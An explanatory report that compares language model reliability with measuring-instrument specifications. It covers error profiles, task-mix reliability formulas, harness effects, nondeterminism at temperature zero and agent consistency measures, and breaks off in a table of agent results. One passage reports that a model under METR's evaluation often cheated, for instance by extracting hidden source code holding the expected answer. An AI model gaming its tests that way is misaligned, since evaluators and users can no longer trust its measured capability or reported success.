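# Range of validity and stability of language model reliability across prompts, domains, languages and versions

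## What does it mean to trust an instrument within stated conditions?

A measuring instrument's range of validity is the set of conditions under which a statement about its errors holds. Its stability is how little those errors change over time. Makers of thermometers, scales and blood glucose meters publish figures for both. People now also rely on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose accuracy varies with the wording of a question, its subject, its language and the version of the program that answers it. Researchers have measured much of this variation, but it is less clear whether their results amount to anything like an instrument's specification. Metrologists, who study measurement, have long written such specifications, so their terms and practices are a sensible place to start.

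### A home blood glucose meter

People with diabetes check their blood sugar at home with a small meter. They insert a disposable strip into the meter and touch the strip to a drop of blood from a fingertip. An enzyme on the strip reacts with the glucose in the blood, and the reaction produces a weak current, which the meter converts into a glucose concentration in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). A healthy adult who has not eaten has less than 100 mg/dL. Some patients use the reading to work out an insulin dose, so a wrong one can hurt them.

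The figures below come from Roche's 2019 package insert for the Accu-Chek Guide test strips, except for the lifetime of the strips, which comes from an evaluation report by Accu-Chek, Roche's brand for diabetes products.

| Item | Stated figure |
|---|---|
| Glucose concentration | 10 to 600 mg/dL |
| Temperature in use | 4 to 45 °C |
| Humidity in use | 10 to 90 % |
| Haematocrit (red cells as a share of blood volume) | 10 to 65 % |
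| Altitude | tests up to 3,094 metres |
| Accuracy | 599 of 600 results within 15 mg/dL or 15 % of the reference value |
| Lifetime of the strips | 18 months from production |

The rows contain the four parts of a specification. The measured interval is 10 to 600 mg/dL, and the operating conditions are temperature, humidity, haematocrit and altitude. The accuracy figure gives the error limits, and the lifetime of the strips sets the period for which the other three parts hold. A laboratory instrument would instead have a date for recalibration, meaning a check against known standards and a new statement of its errors; a strip is cheap enough to throw away. The layout is not unique to glucose meters. IEC's *Electrical and electronic measurement equipment*, a 2001 standard on how makers should express performance, has clauses on ranges, limits of uncertainty and outside influences. It leaves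 the choice of which influences to list to the standard for each type of product.

The error limits describe how often results fall within a given distance of the reference value. ISO 15197:2013, the international standard for blood glucose meters, requires at least 95 percent of results to be within about 15 mg/dL of that value at concentrations below about 100 mg/dL, and within 15 percent at higher ones. Roche reports that, at the higher concentrations, 71.5 percent of its results were within 5 percent and 97.6 percent were within 10 percent. A patient whose meter reads 200 mg/dL can expect a laboratory result between about 190 and 210 most of the time, but cannot rule out 175. Accu-Chek reports that the standard also requires at least 99 percent of results to fall in the two mildest zones of a grid that grades errors by their effect on treatment. Together these figures form an error profile,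 which describes how often the meter errs, in what ways and how badly. They give its reliability, the probability that it meets a stated requirement under stated conditions of use. They do not guarantee any single reading, and whether a good record justifies believing a particular result is a question for the theory of knowledge.

To test repeatability, Accu-Chek measured the same blood 300 times, with strips from thirty vials in three production lots. The readings averaged 132 mg/dL, with a standard deviation of 2.8 mg/dL, or about 2 percent. A meter could do well on this test and still read 20 percent too high every time, so makers report repeatability and agreement with a laboratory separately.

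The company found the haematocrit range by experiment. It took blood at five glucose levels, varied the haematocrit in steps from 10 to 65 percent, and checked how far the average reading moved from its value at a normal 42 percent. The permitted shift was 10 percent, or about 10 mg/dL at low concentrations. The company's main accuracy study could not have established this range, because its patients' haematocrits ran only from 32 to 51 percent. But varying one condition at a time can miss errors caused by two conditions in combination. For example, according to the manual for a different meter, hosted on ManualsOnline, owners who get a reading above 180 mg/dL near the cold end of the temperature range should repeat the test in a warmer place.

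A range of validity is what a maker will vouch for on the basis of its tests, and a device may work perfectly well a little beyond it. In the 2019 insert, Roche only reported tests up to 3,094 metres. Its later multilingual insert, *羅氏智航血糖試紙* (2021), added an instruction not to use the system any higher. That limit matches the highest altitude tested, so it doesn't imply that anyone found a fault at 3,100 metres. For the American market, Accu-Chek sells strips under the same catalogue numbers with a measuring interval of 20 to 600 mg/dL and a lowest temperature of 43 °F (about 6 °C).

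The meter detects some breaches of the conditions. According to Roche's *User's Manual* (2024), it displays an error message when the temperature is too high or too low, and "LO" or "HI" when the glucose is below or above the range it can measure. Patients have to check other conditions themselves. Roche tells them to read the date on the strip container before each test and to ask a healthcare professional if they do not know their haematocrit.

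### The terms of metrology

The International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, provides the standard definitions. It defines a *rated operating condition* as one that must hold during a measurement for an instrument to perform as designed. Such conditions usually specify intervals for both the quantity measured and the influences on it, so strictly speaking, the range of 10 to 600 mg/dL is also a rated operating condition.

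OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (third edition, 2012 printing) defines an *influence quantity* as one that alters the relation between what the instrument shows and the result without changing the quantity measured. Haematocrit is an example. On the meter in ManualsLib's *Warnings, Precautions and Limitations*, a haematocrit below 30 percent may produce falsely high readings, and one above 55 percent may produce falsely low ones. The Accu-Chek Guide meter sends alternating current through the blood before it measures the glucose, and corrects the result for haematocrit and temperature. Once someone knows that an influence quantity matters, a designer can correct for it or restrict it.

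*Stability* is the property of an instrument whose measuring characteristics remain constant over time. JCGM uses *instrumental drift* for the loss of that property, when an instrument's readings change continuously or in steps because the instrument itself has changed. JCGM excludes changes caused by the quantity measured or by any recognised influence quantity. A glucose meter has not drifted if its reading changes because the patient's glucose rose after lunch or the kitchen got hot. The exclusion covers only recognised influences, and one that nobody has identified will look exactly like drift.

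The third edition of the vocabulary dates from 2008, with minor corrections in 2012, and remains the reference until the committee publishes the fourth. JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) records that in January 2026 the committee agreed to put the final draft of the fourth edition to a six-month vote of its member organisations. The text sent to the national bodies, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), was open for voting from 21 April to 14 July 2026. That text keeps entries for all four terms. The committee next meets on 22 January 2027.

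### When to check again

Roche can print a date on a strip because it makes strips in large lots and can watch some of them age. Perrigo, which sells a different meter, is stricter about opened containers and tells owners to discard the strips 90 days after they first open the vial. For instruments that stay in service for years, somebody has to decide how long to wait between calibrations. The usual guidance comes from two international bodies, ILAC for laboratory accreditation and OIML for legal metrology. Their *Guidelines for the determination of recalibration intervals of measuring equipment* (2022) is a new edition that replaced *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007).

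The first calibration interval is an informed guess. Under the 2007 guidance, an experienced person estimates how long the instrument will probably stay within its maximum permissible error, the largest error that its use allows. The estimate draws on the maker's advice, the severity of use, the surroundings and published data on similar devices. Later intervals are based on the instrument's own record. ILAC and OIML advise against fixing an interval by "engineering intuition" and never reviewing it.

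The simplest method of review is called the "staircase". Each time the laboratory calibrates the instrument, it lengthens the next interval if the error is within, for example, 80 percent of the permissible maximum, and shortens it if the error exceeds the maximum. Suppose a thermometer must stay within 0.5 °C and has its first check after 12 months. If the error is 0.4 °C or less, the laboratory sets the next interval to more than 12 months. If the error is more than 0.5 °C, it sets the interval to less than 12 months.

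- The first check finds an error of 0.2 °C. The laboratory extends the interval, say to 18 months.
- The second finds 0.45 °C. The thermometer still passes, but with too little margin to earn more time, and the interval stays at 18 months.
- The third finds 0.6 °C. The laboratory goes back to 12 months, and it now has to doubt readings from the past year and a half.

A control chart makes fuller use of the record. The laboratory plots the error found at each calibration against time and calculates the drift and scatter. Suppose yearly checks of another thermometer found errors of 0.05, 0.14, 0.26 and 0.35 °C, a drift of 0.10 °C a year. With an allowance of 0.05 °C for scatter, the error can be allowed to grow from 0.35 to 0.45 °C before the next check, which is therefore due in one year. This calculation assumes that next year will resemble the last three, so ILAC and OIML ask for considerable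 knowledge of how the instrument, or others like it, varies before anyone relies on the method. They also call it very difficult to apply to complex instruments.

They describe frequent checks in service for those instruments. A small test device measures a few critical characteristics, perhaps every day, and the instrument goes for full calibration only if it fails this check. These checks can miss a fault in a characteristic that the test device does not measure. Owners of glucose meters do something similar with control solution, a liquid with a known amount of glucose. The FDA, the American regulator, recommends regular tests with it, and Accu-Chek lists when to test: after opening a new box of strips, after dropping the meter, or when a result does not match how the patient feels. Roche accepts readings of 30 to 60 mg/dL for one solution and 252 to 342 mg/dL for the other. These ranges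 are about as wide as the permitted error, so the test will detect a spoiled strip but not a small drift.

### Two ways in which trust fails

A glucose reading can mislead because someone took it outside the meter's stated conditions, such as at 2 °C in a parked car or from a patient with a haematocrit of 70 percent. The specification is still true, but it doesn't apply to that reading. If the printed ranges cover the factor that caused the error, the user can detect the problem by checking the circumstances against them, without a laboratory or a second instrument.

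A reading can also mislead when every stated condition is met, if the instrument itself has changed. A strip from a badly closed container may have absorbed moisture weeks ago and no longer meet its specification, even though the kitchen is at 21 °C and the patient's blood is normal. Only a comparison with something of known value, such as the control solution or a laboratory test, will reveal this; checking the ranges again will not.

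Range and stability require different kinds of evidence. Tests across many conditions on one day establish a range, but they don't show whether the same figures will hold in six months. Repeated tests under one set of conditions can establish stability only under those conditions. Much of the difficulty with language models comes from needing both kinds of evidence at once for a system that has very many possible conditions and changes version often.

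### What a language model is

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes, for each word or word fragment (*token*) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The computation uses billions of stored numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on a very large body of text and then on examples and ratings of good answers. To write an answer, the program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

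The *prompt* is the text given to a language model. In a chatbot, it usually contains more than the user's question, because the company running the service puts its own instructions in front. These instructions, called the *system prompt*, may set the tone, forbid certain subjects or supply the date, and users often cannot see them. If two people type the same question into two products built on the same model, the model may therefore receive different prompts.

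*Sampling temperature* is a setting that controls how the program picks a token. For a temperature T above zero, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative 0.2. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities stay the same. At 0.5 they become 0.94 and 0.06, and at 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. At a temperature of 0, the program by convention always takes the most probable token. At any higher temperature, the same prompt can produce different answers even if the model has not changed.

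Developers and researchers measure accuracy with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A score of 90 percent on 1,000 examination questions means 900 correct answers to those questions, in that wording and under those settings. The closest equivalent in the glucose meter's papers is the table of 600 results. But Roche can also state the interval its samples came from, while people who build benchmarks can seldom state so definitely the range their tasks came from.

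Models also come in versions. A *snapshot* is a dated version that the provider promises to keep fixed. An *alias* is a general name that the provider can point at one snapshot today and a newer one next month. The user queries a whole system, which includes the weights, system prompt, settings, filters, hardware, and any tools such as web search. A change to any of these can change the answers.

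Metrologists have begun to take an interest in artificial intelligence. A JCGM working group held a workshop on it in November 2025, and JCGM lists among the lessons the need for shared terms and the value of metrological principles for assuring the quality of AI results. The draft fourth edition of JCGM's metrology vocabulary also has a new chapter on nominal properties, such as blood group, which have no size or order. Many language model answers are more like a blood group than a glucose level, because they can be wrong but not by a measurable amount.

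A language model's counterpart to Roche's insert would need to describe the questions the model can answer, in place of the range of 10 to 600 mg/dL. In place of temperature and haematocrit, it would list influence factors, a broader term than influence quantities because wording and language are not quantities. It would also need to count errors, grade them by severity, and give a date or an event after which someone must check the figures again. But can a system have such a specification if it accepts any text and its provider can replace it without changing its name?

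## What would a comparable specification for a language model contain?

Software engineers cannot test a large program on every possible input, so they have long estimated how often it will fail for people who use it in a particular way. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies this practice to language models. Zhao proposes stating how often a given group of users will encounter a given kind of failure with a fixed version of a service, instead of giving a single figure for a model's general reliability.

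Zhao's example is a customer-support chatbot that reads a summary of the customer's account and the company's policy documents. It answers questions about bills and can recommend transferring the customer to staff, but it cannot change the account. A serious failure is materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account details, or a false report that the dispute is settled. Zhao would accept the chatbot for billing disputes only if the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the probability of such a failure is below 2.5 percent per conversation. The numbers are hypothetical, but the claim has much the same parts as the package insert for glucose strips.

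| Part of the specification | Glucose strips | Customer-support chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | 10 to 600 mg/dL | billing disputes brought by a stated group of customers |
| Operating conditions | temperature, humidity, haematocrit, altitude | a fixed version of the whole service; no memory carried over between conversations |
| Standard of comparison | reference value | written grading rules, with some cases checked by experts |
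| Error limits | 599 of 600 results within 15 mg/dL or 15 % | upper bound on serious failures below 2.5 % |
| How long it holds | 18 months from production | until a review date, or until the service, its users or the grading changes |

The error limits need a figure for how often the model fails in ordinary use, which a benchmark score does not automatically provide. Zhao distinguishes testing that looks for faults, which favours hard and suspicious cases, from acceptance testing, which imitates ordinary use to estimate how often failures will occur. In an old study of nine IBM software products, E. N. Adams found that about a third of the faults examined would each cause trouble only about once in 5,000 years of use. Repairing 100 of these would prevent one failure in 50 years, while repairing a single fault that appears every five years would prevent ten. A benchmark of hard questions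 can reveal a model's weaknesses, but its score is not the failure rate customers will experience unless someone can connect its questions to what customers ask.

### From task frequencies to a probability of success

The connection has three parts. The first is the *operational profile*, which gives the share P(d) of conversations in a given use in which users bring task d. The second is K(x | d), the share of users with task d who put it in the form x. The third is s(d, x), the chance that the *served system* (the model together with its system prompt, settings and tools) meets the requirement when it receives task d in that form.

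Zhao describes the combination in words. As a formula, the reliability R of the service for these users is:

R = Σ_d P(d) × Σ_x K(x | d) × s(d, x)

The inner sum gives the success rate on one task, averaged over the ways people phrase it. The outer sum averages over the tasks. Suppose customers have only two tasks, and for each one 60 percent write in full sentences and 40 percent in fragments such as "charged twice??". These figures are invented.

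| Task | Share of conversations | Success with full sentences | Success with fragments | Success on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a charge | 70 % | 98 % | 93 % | 96 % |
| Dispute a duplicate charge | 30 % | 95 % | 80 % | 89 % |

The reliability is 0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.89, or 93.9 percent. A tester who wrote every test question in full sentences would have found 97.1 percent and reported less than half the true failure rate.

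How often customers use each wording is probably the hardest part to obtain. Researchers can easily generate paraphrases, some of which change a model's accuracy a great deal, but that does not show how often customers write them. Zhao suggests learning the frequencies from users' past edits and from naturally occurring messages. If the tester draws real messages at random from the company's records, weighting them by these frequencies would count the frequencies twice, because the sample already contains the wordings in the right proportions.

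The same model's overall accuracy can change with the mix of tasks it is given. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested four models on programming and reading tasks in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 90.9 percent of questions correctly on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and 55.2 percent on RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice reading questions for high school students. For a user whose work is 90 percent BoolQ questions and 10 percent RACE-H questions, the expected accuracy is 0.9 × 90.9 + 0.1 × 55.2, or 87.3 percent. With the proportions reversed, it is 58.8 percent.

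The gap widens over longer runs of tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability of completing the next n tasks without a failure. If the tasks are independent, this is the probability of completing one task raised to the power n. The first user has about a 26 percent chance of ten correct answers in a row, and the second about 0.5 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0 and 84.0 percent on the two tests, so the same change of mix lowers its single-task probability only from 89.4 to 84.6 percent. A user unsure of their mix of tasks might therefore prefer a model with even results to one with a higher average.

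These mixes are assumptions and were not observed in anyone's work. The 55.2 percent is also odd, since the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 82.0 percent on the same questions. The paper's description of its graphs also ranks the models differently from its table of scores. The example therefore illustrates the arithmetic better than it demonstrates a weakness of GPT-4o.

### How many conversations are enough?

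To use Zhao's criterion, the company must decide how many conversations to test. If the chatbot's true rate of serious failure is 2.5 percent, the probability that none of n independent conversations contains a serious failure is 0.975^n, which is 5.04 percent for 118 conversations and 4.92 percent for 119. So if the company samples 119 real customer conversations at random and finds no serious failure, it can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 2.5 percent.

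This test is short, but a good chatbot will often fail it. One with a true rate of 1 percent, well within the requirement, has only about a 30 percent chance of completing 119 conversations without a serious failure. The company can allow for one failure by planning 188 conversations from the start. It cannot plan 119 and extend the test to 188 after a failure, because a chatbot with a true rate of 2.5 percent would then have a 7.5 percent chance of passing.

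In Zhao's example, the estimated rate is 1.8 percent and the upper bound is 2.9 percent. The estimate meets the 2.5 percent criterion but the bound does not, so the company should not accept the chatbot on this evidence. The company has not shown that the true rate is above 2.5 percent either, and more testing might show whether it is.

All of these calculations assume independent conversations. Suppose the company tests 120 conversations from only 12 billing errors, each affecting ten customers. For each error, the chatbot looks up the same policy page for all ten customers and either advises them all correctly or misleads them all. The 120 transcripts then provide only 12 independent observations. If the company finds no serious failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the serious failure rate is about 22 percent, nearly nine times what the criterion allows.

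Real dependence is seldom this complete, and its strength is hard to know in advance. Zhao lists shared customers, incidents, retrieved documents and server routes among its causes, and recommends recording them so that testers can group related conversations in the analysis. Memory is another cause. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to tasks that each begin in a fresh chat. They also ran 300 BoolQ questions in one continuous session, where the stored conversation grew to about 200 kilobytes. They assumed that dependence grows in proportion to the stored text and calculated how much their estimates would change as a result. The experiment does not show that this assumption is right.

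The calculation also assumes that the judge, whether a person or another language model, recognises every serious failure. If the judge catches only 80 percent of them, a true failure rate of 2.5 percent will look like 2 percent, and the company will need 149 conversations without a reported failure instead of 119. If the judge catches half, the company will need 239. The judge may also report failures that did not happen. If it does so in 2 percent of good conversations, a perfect chatbot has only a 9 percent chance of passing the original 119-conversation test.

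A company can correct for such errors only if it knows how common they are, which is why Zhao wants experts to check a sample of the judge's decisions. If the judge is biased, it will not help to test more conversations or to add a second judge with the same bias, which would make the same mistakes. Model judges have several known biases, including a preference for longer answers and for their own. A glucose laboratory has an easier task because it can compare its method with solutions of known concentration. Good billing advice has no such reference standard, though experts can agree on many of the clear cases.

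### The served system and the definition of failure

A specification also has to identify the tested system by more than the model's name. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent for the same OpenAI model on the same puzzle games, in which players have to work out the rules by trial and error. The scores differ because ARC Prize ran the model in two *harnesses*, programs that pass each screen to the model, return its moves to the game, and control what it can remember.

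In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using OpenAI features built for the purpose. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning effort settings, but this explains little of the gap. At the "high" setting, the model scored 54.8 percent in the Standard harness and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter harness. At "max", it scored 62.7 and 98.6 percent. Across all twelve combinations of harness and effort, the scores range from 17.5 to 99.9 percent.

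Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but it reasonably argues that this setup is closer to what users of its products get.

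ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with its maker's own tools. Someone who plans to use a model needs the result for the setup they will use. Scores from the two harnesses are not comparable. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, set Astra's 99.9 percent against 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower score came from the Standard harness.

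The definition of failure can matter even more. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task, in the time that a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

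| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 % confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, and a customer who wants working software would probably agree. But METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The interval in the middle row is wide partly because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The estimate changes by a factor of more than twenty between the first row and the third, so nobody can use such a figure without knowing which rule for counting cheating produced it.

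The specification also needs a rule for whether less dramatic outcomes count as failures. The support chatbot may hand a difficult dispute to staff, which some companies would count as a success and others as a failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 257 short programming problems and found a success rate of 47.1 percent when only the first attempt counted, and 49.4 percent when one correct program out of three was enough. The second figure is useful only to people who can tell which of the three programs is correct.

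### Tests for agents

Zhao leaves *agents*, systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a booking database, for later work. Agents can do damage along the way even if their final answer is right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on practice in aviation, nuclear power and car making to divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in all.

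| Dimension | What it covers | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar steps and similar costs | five runs of every task |
| Robustness | whether success survives rewording, tool faults and changes of format | five paraphrases of every task; faults injected with a probability of 20 %; renamed fields and altered data formats |
| Predictability | whether the agent's confidence matches its results | the agent rates its own confidence after each task |
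| Safety | how often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | a language model reads the record of the run and grades any violations |

Rabanser and colleagues applied the tests to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 problems that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps, and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions in the other 24. Accuracy was higher on these 26 tasks than on the full set, and the agents' confidence matched their results better. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is rightly sure of its answer looks overconfident.

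Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. The agents' confidence became more accurate and they broke fewer rules. The most common violations in the airline tasks were wrong charges and refunds. Consistency changed little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled faulty tools well, but their ability to handle reworded instructions varied widely.

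Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" differently from Zhao. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that fails every time also scores 1. They intended this because they wanted measures independent of accuracy. It makes sense for an engineer planning around a system's weaknesses, but a customer with a wrong refund gains nothing from an agent that makes the same mistake every time. Their robustness score, which is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy and capped at 1, has a similar limitation. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, the score stays at 1.

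These tests produce a much more detailed error profile than a benchmark score does and, like the glucose standard, grade errors by severity. They do not produce a failure rate for any particular group of users, because the experimenters chose the injected fault rate of 20 percent rather than estimating how often an airline's booking system breaks down. Zhao's frequencies, if someone measured them, could supply the weights needed to calculate such a rate. The results also cover only two sets of tasks, with one harness for each, and depend on a language model to judge safety. The paper recommends repeating such tests over time and setting minimum scores before a company lets an agent act without supervision.

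### A research programme

Zhao presents the whole procedure as a research programme with six strands: the claim itself, the task frequencies, the grading of failures, the variation in wording, the dependence between conversations, and the final statistical estimate with its rules for reassessment. Methods exist for each strand, mostly from older software engineering, but no study has combined them for a language model and checked the result against what later happened to users.

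HIP-LLM, a method from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, is the closest thing to a working version. An assessor states a range of prior beliefs about the model's reliability, and the method updates them with test results to produce a range of estimates that narrows as data accumulate. In a trial on simulated data with a true reliability of 58.6 percent, its central estimates came within about one percentage point of that figure when samples were large. But for two of the three task mixes in the trial, the published central estimates lie entirely below the published 90 percent intervals. This is impossible under the paper's definitions, so some of the published numbers must be wrong.

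Better statistical methods would not remove the shortage of data. A company's records may contain few examples of a rare but costly request, privacy rules may prevent it from linking conversations by the same person, and customers with complaints may leave more feedback than satisfied ones. The number of combinations of task, wording and version is another obstacle. Zhao accepts that several failure rates may fit the same records, in which case the assessor should report a cautious upper bound or say that the evidence does not support the claim. Zhao proposes to validate the method by comparing its predictions with failures in later use, and by checking, in controlled studies where the true failure rate is known, whether the stated bounds hold as often as they should.

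## Does a model give the same answer to the same question twice?

In Zhao's formula, a service's success on a given message is a probability, because the same chatbot can answer one customer correctly and mislead another who typed the same words. Some of this variation is deliberate. At any temperature above zero, the program draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, and small chances of divergence add up over a long answer. Suppose an answer contains 20 places where the model gives one word a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. Two runs have a 0.68 probability of picking the same word at any one of these places, but only about one pair of runs in 2,200 will agree at all 20.

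A user who wants less variation can lower the temperature if the provider allows it, but many providers don't for *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that Microsoft lists temperature as unsupported for reasoning models on its Azure service, and that DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. In the paper's test, DeepSeek's R1 received the same prompt twice with the temperature set to zero and gave the same correct answer both times, but with different derivations. Users who keep the default settings often don't know what they are. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) made 200 identical requests to each of several hosted models and had to record the default settings as unknown.

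### Why temperature zero is not enough

The same prompt often produces different text even at a temperature of zero, where the program makes no random draws and its output should not vary. *GYROval* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that "results will not be fully deterministic" at this setting.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of an addition can depend on its order:

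(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the exact sum of 0.1 and 10²⁰ has 22 digits. The usual format keeps about 16, so the 0.1 disappears before the subtraction. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

To compute the probability of a token, a language model adds up many long lists of numbers. A server does this for many users' requests together, in a *batch*, on graphics processors with many cores. When the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum alone. When the batch is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the program splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial results. Splitting a sum changes the order in which the same numbers are added, which sometimes changes the rounding.

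*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, identified changing server load as the main reason hosted models vary at temperature zero. (Inference is the running of a trained model.) Load affects how many requests are processed together in a batch, which can change the answer. The lab showed that the same batch gives the same result every time, and that the calculations in question do not depend on the order in which cores finish their work, which engineers had often blamed. Users cannot see who else is using the server, so the effects of its load can look like chance.

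A rounding error can change the text only where two tokens are almost equally probable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical variation hardly affects token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8. Once one token differs, the model computes every later token from a different text, and the two answers can become more different.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model at temperature zero. It received 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", which are both true because Queens is part of the city.

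The lab then replaced the server's *kernels*, the small programs that do the arithmetic, with *batch-invariant* ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. All 1,000 answers were now identical. The new kernels were slower. In a test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, answering 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Engineers have since reduced this slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) found that with the early batch-invariant kernels, a single request for repeatable output in a batch of 11 cut the whole batch's throughput by 56 percent. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Detent* that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and that the variation arises when the server switches between them. Their system fixes the choice of kernel in advance for each kind of traffic. By their own measurements, it takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token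 as a standard server, while the repeatable modes built into two widely used server programs take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the shape of the batch constant and reports a slowdown of 5.4 to 6.9 percent.

### How much do the answers change?

Xin and colleagues also measured how server load affects correctness. They gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero on a standard server, first eight at a time, then 64, then all at once.

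| Model | Problems with changed text | Problems with a changed final answer | Accuracy at the three loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 | 33 | 93.7, 93.9 and 94.0 % |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 | 16 | 94.7, 94.9 and 94.6 % |

The load changed the wording of more than half of Qwen's answers and the result of one in 40, but accuracy stayed at about 94 percent because about as many answers became right as became wrong. Whether a pupil got the right answer to a particular problem could still depend on how busy the server was. The effect may be larger when models write long chains of reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different reasoning and affect accuracy.

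How much a hosted model's answers vary depends heavily on what counts as the same answer. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested 14 commercial services and found that none returned the same output every time for every prompt, and that 12 changed the verdict of at least one assessment. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) used a looser standard. It asked 270 computer security questions ten times each and counted a question as consistently answered if the ten answers were more likely to support than to contradict one another. GPT 5.5 was consistent on 97.0 percent of the questions, Gemini 3.1 on 94.4 percent and Claude 4.7 on 92.2 percent. Some inconsistent answers still scored well for quality. When asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe, Claude said in one run that it guarantees two things and in another that it guarantees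 only encryption, and both answers scored at least 9.

Short factual answers vary less between runs than judgements or explanations. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), researchers ran a DeepSeek model eight times on the same scientific paper. On a scale where 1 means identical, its factual answers had an average similarity of 0.92 and its explanations 0.55. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered moral questions about healthcare on a rating scale, ten times each. The typical configuration gave its most common rating in 63 to 84 percent of runs, depending on the question. Anyone who repeats old questions to detect an unannounced model update has to allow for this much variation.

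### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Variation matters more for agents, because they have many steps in which to go wrong and may do the same job thousands of times. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, the customer service benchmark, introduced a measure for this called *pass^k*: the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. An older measure, *pass@k*, is the probability that it succeeds in at least one of them. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of success in each attempt and the attempts are independent, then for eight attempts:

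pass^8 = 0.9⁸ = 0.43

pass@8 = 1 − 0.1⁸ = 0.99999999

The same agent scores almost perfectly on pass@k but below 50% on pass^k. Pass@k measures whether at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it suits a programmer who can test eight attempts and keep one that works. An airline that has to serve eight customers with the same request needs pass^k, which measures whether all k attempts succeed.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, 20 times each. A program checked the company's records afterwards for wrong, missing or extra changes. These are the results for four of the 18 models:

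| Model | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 % | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 % | 462 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 % | 360 | 231 |
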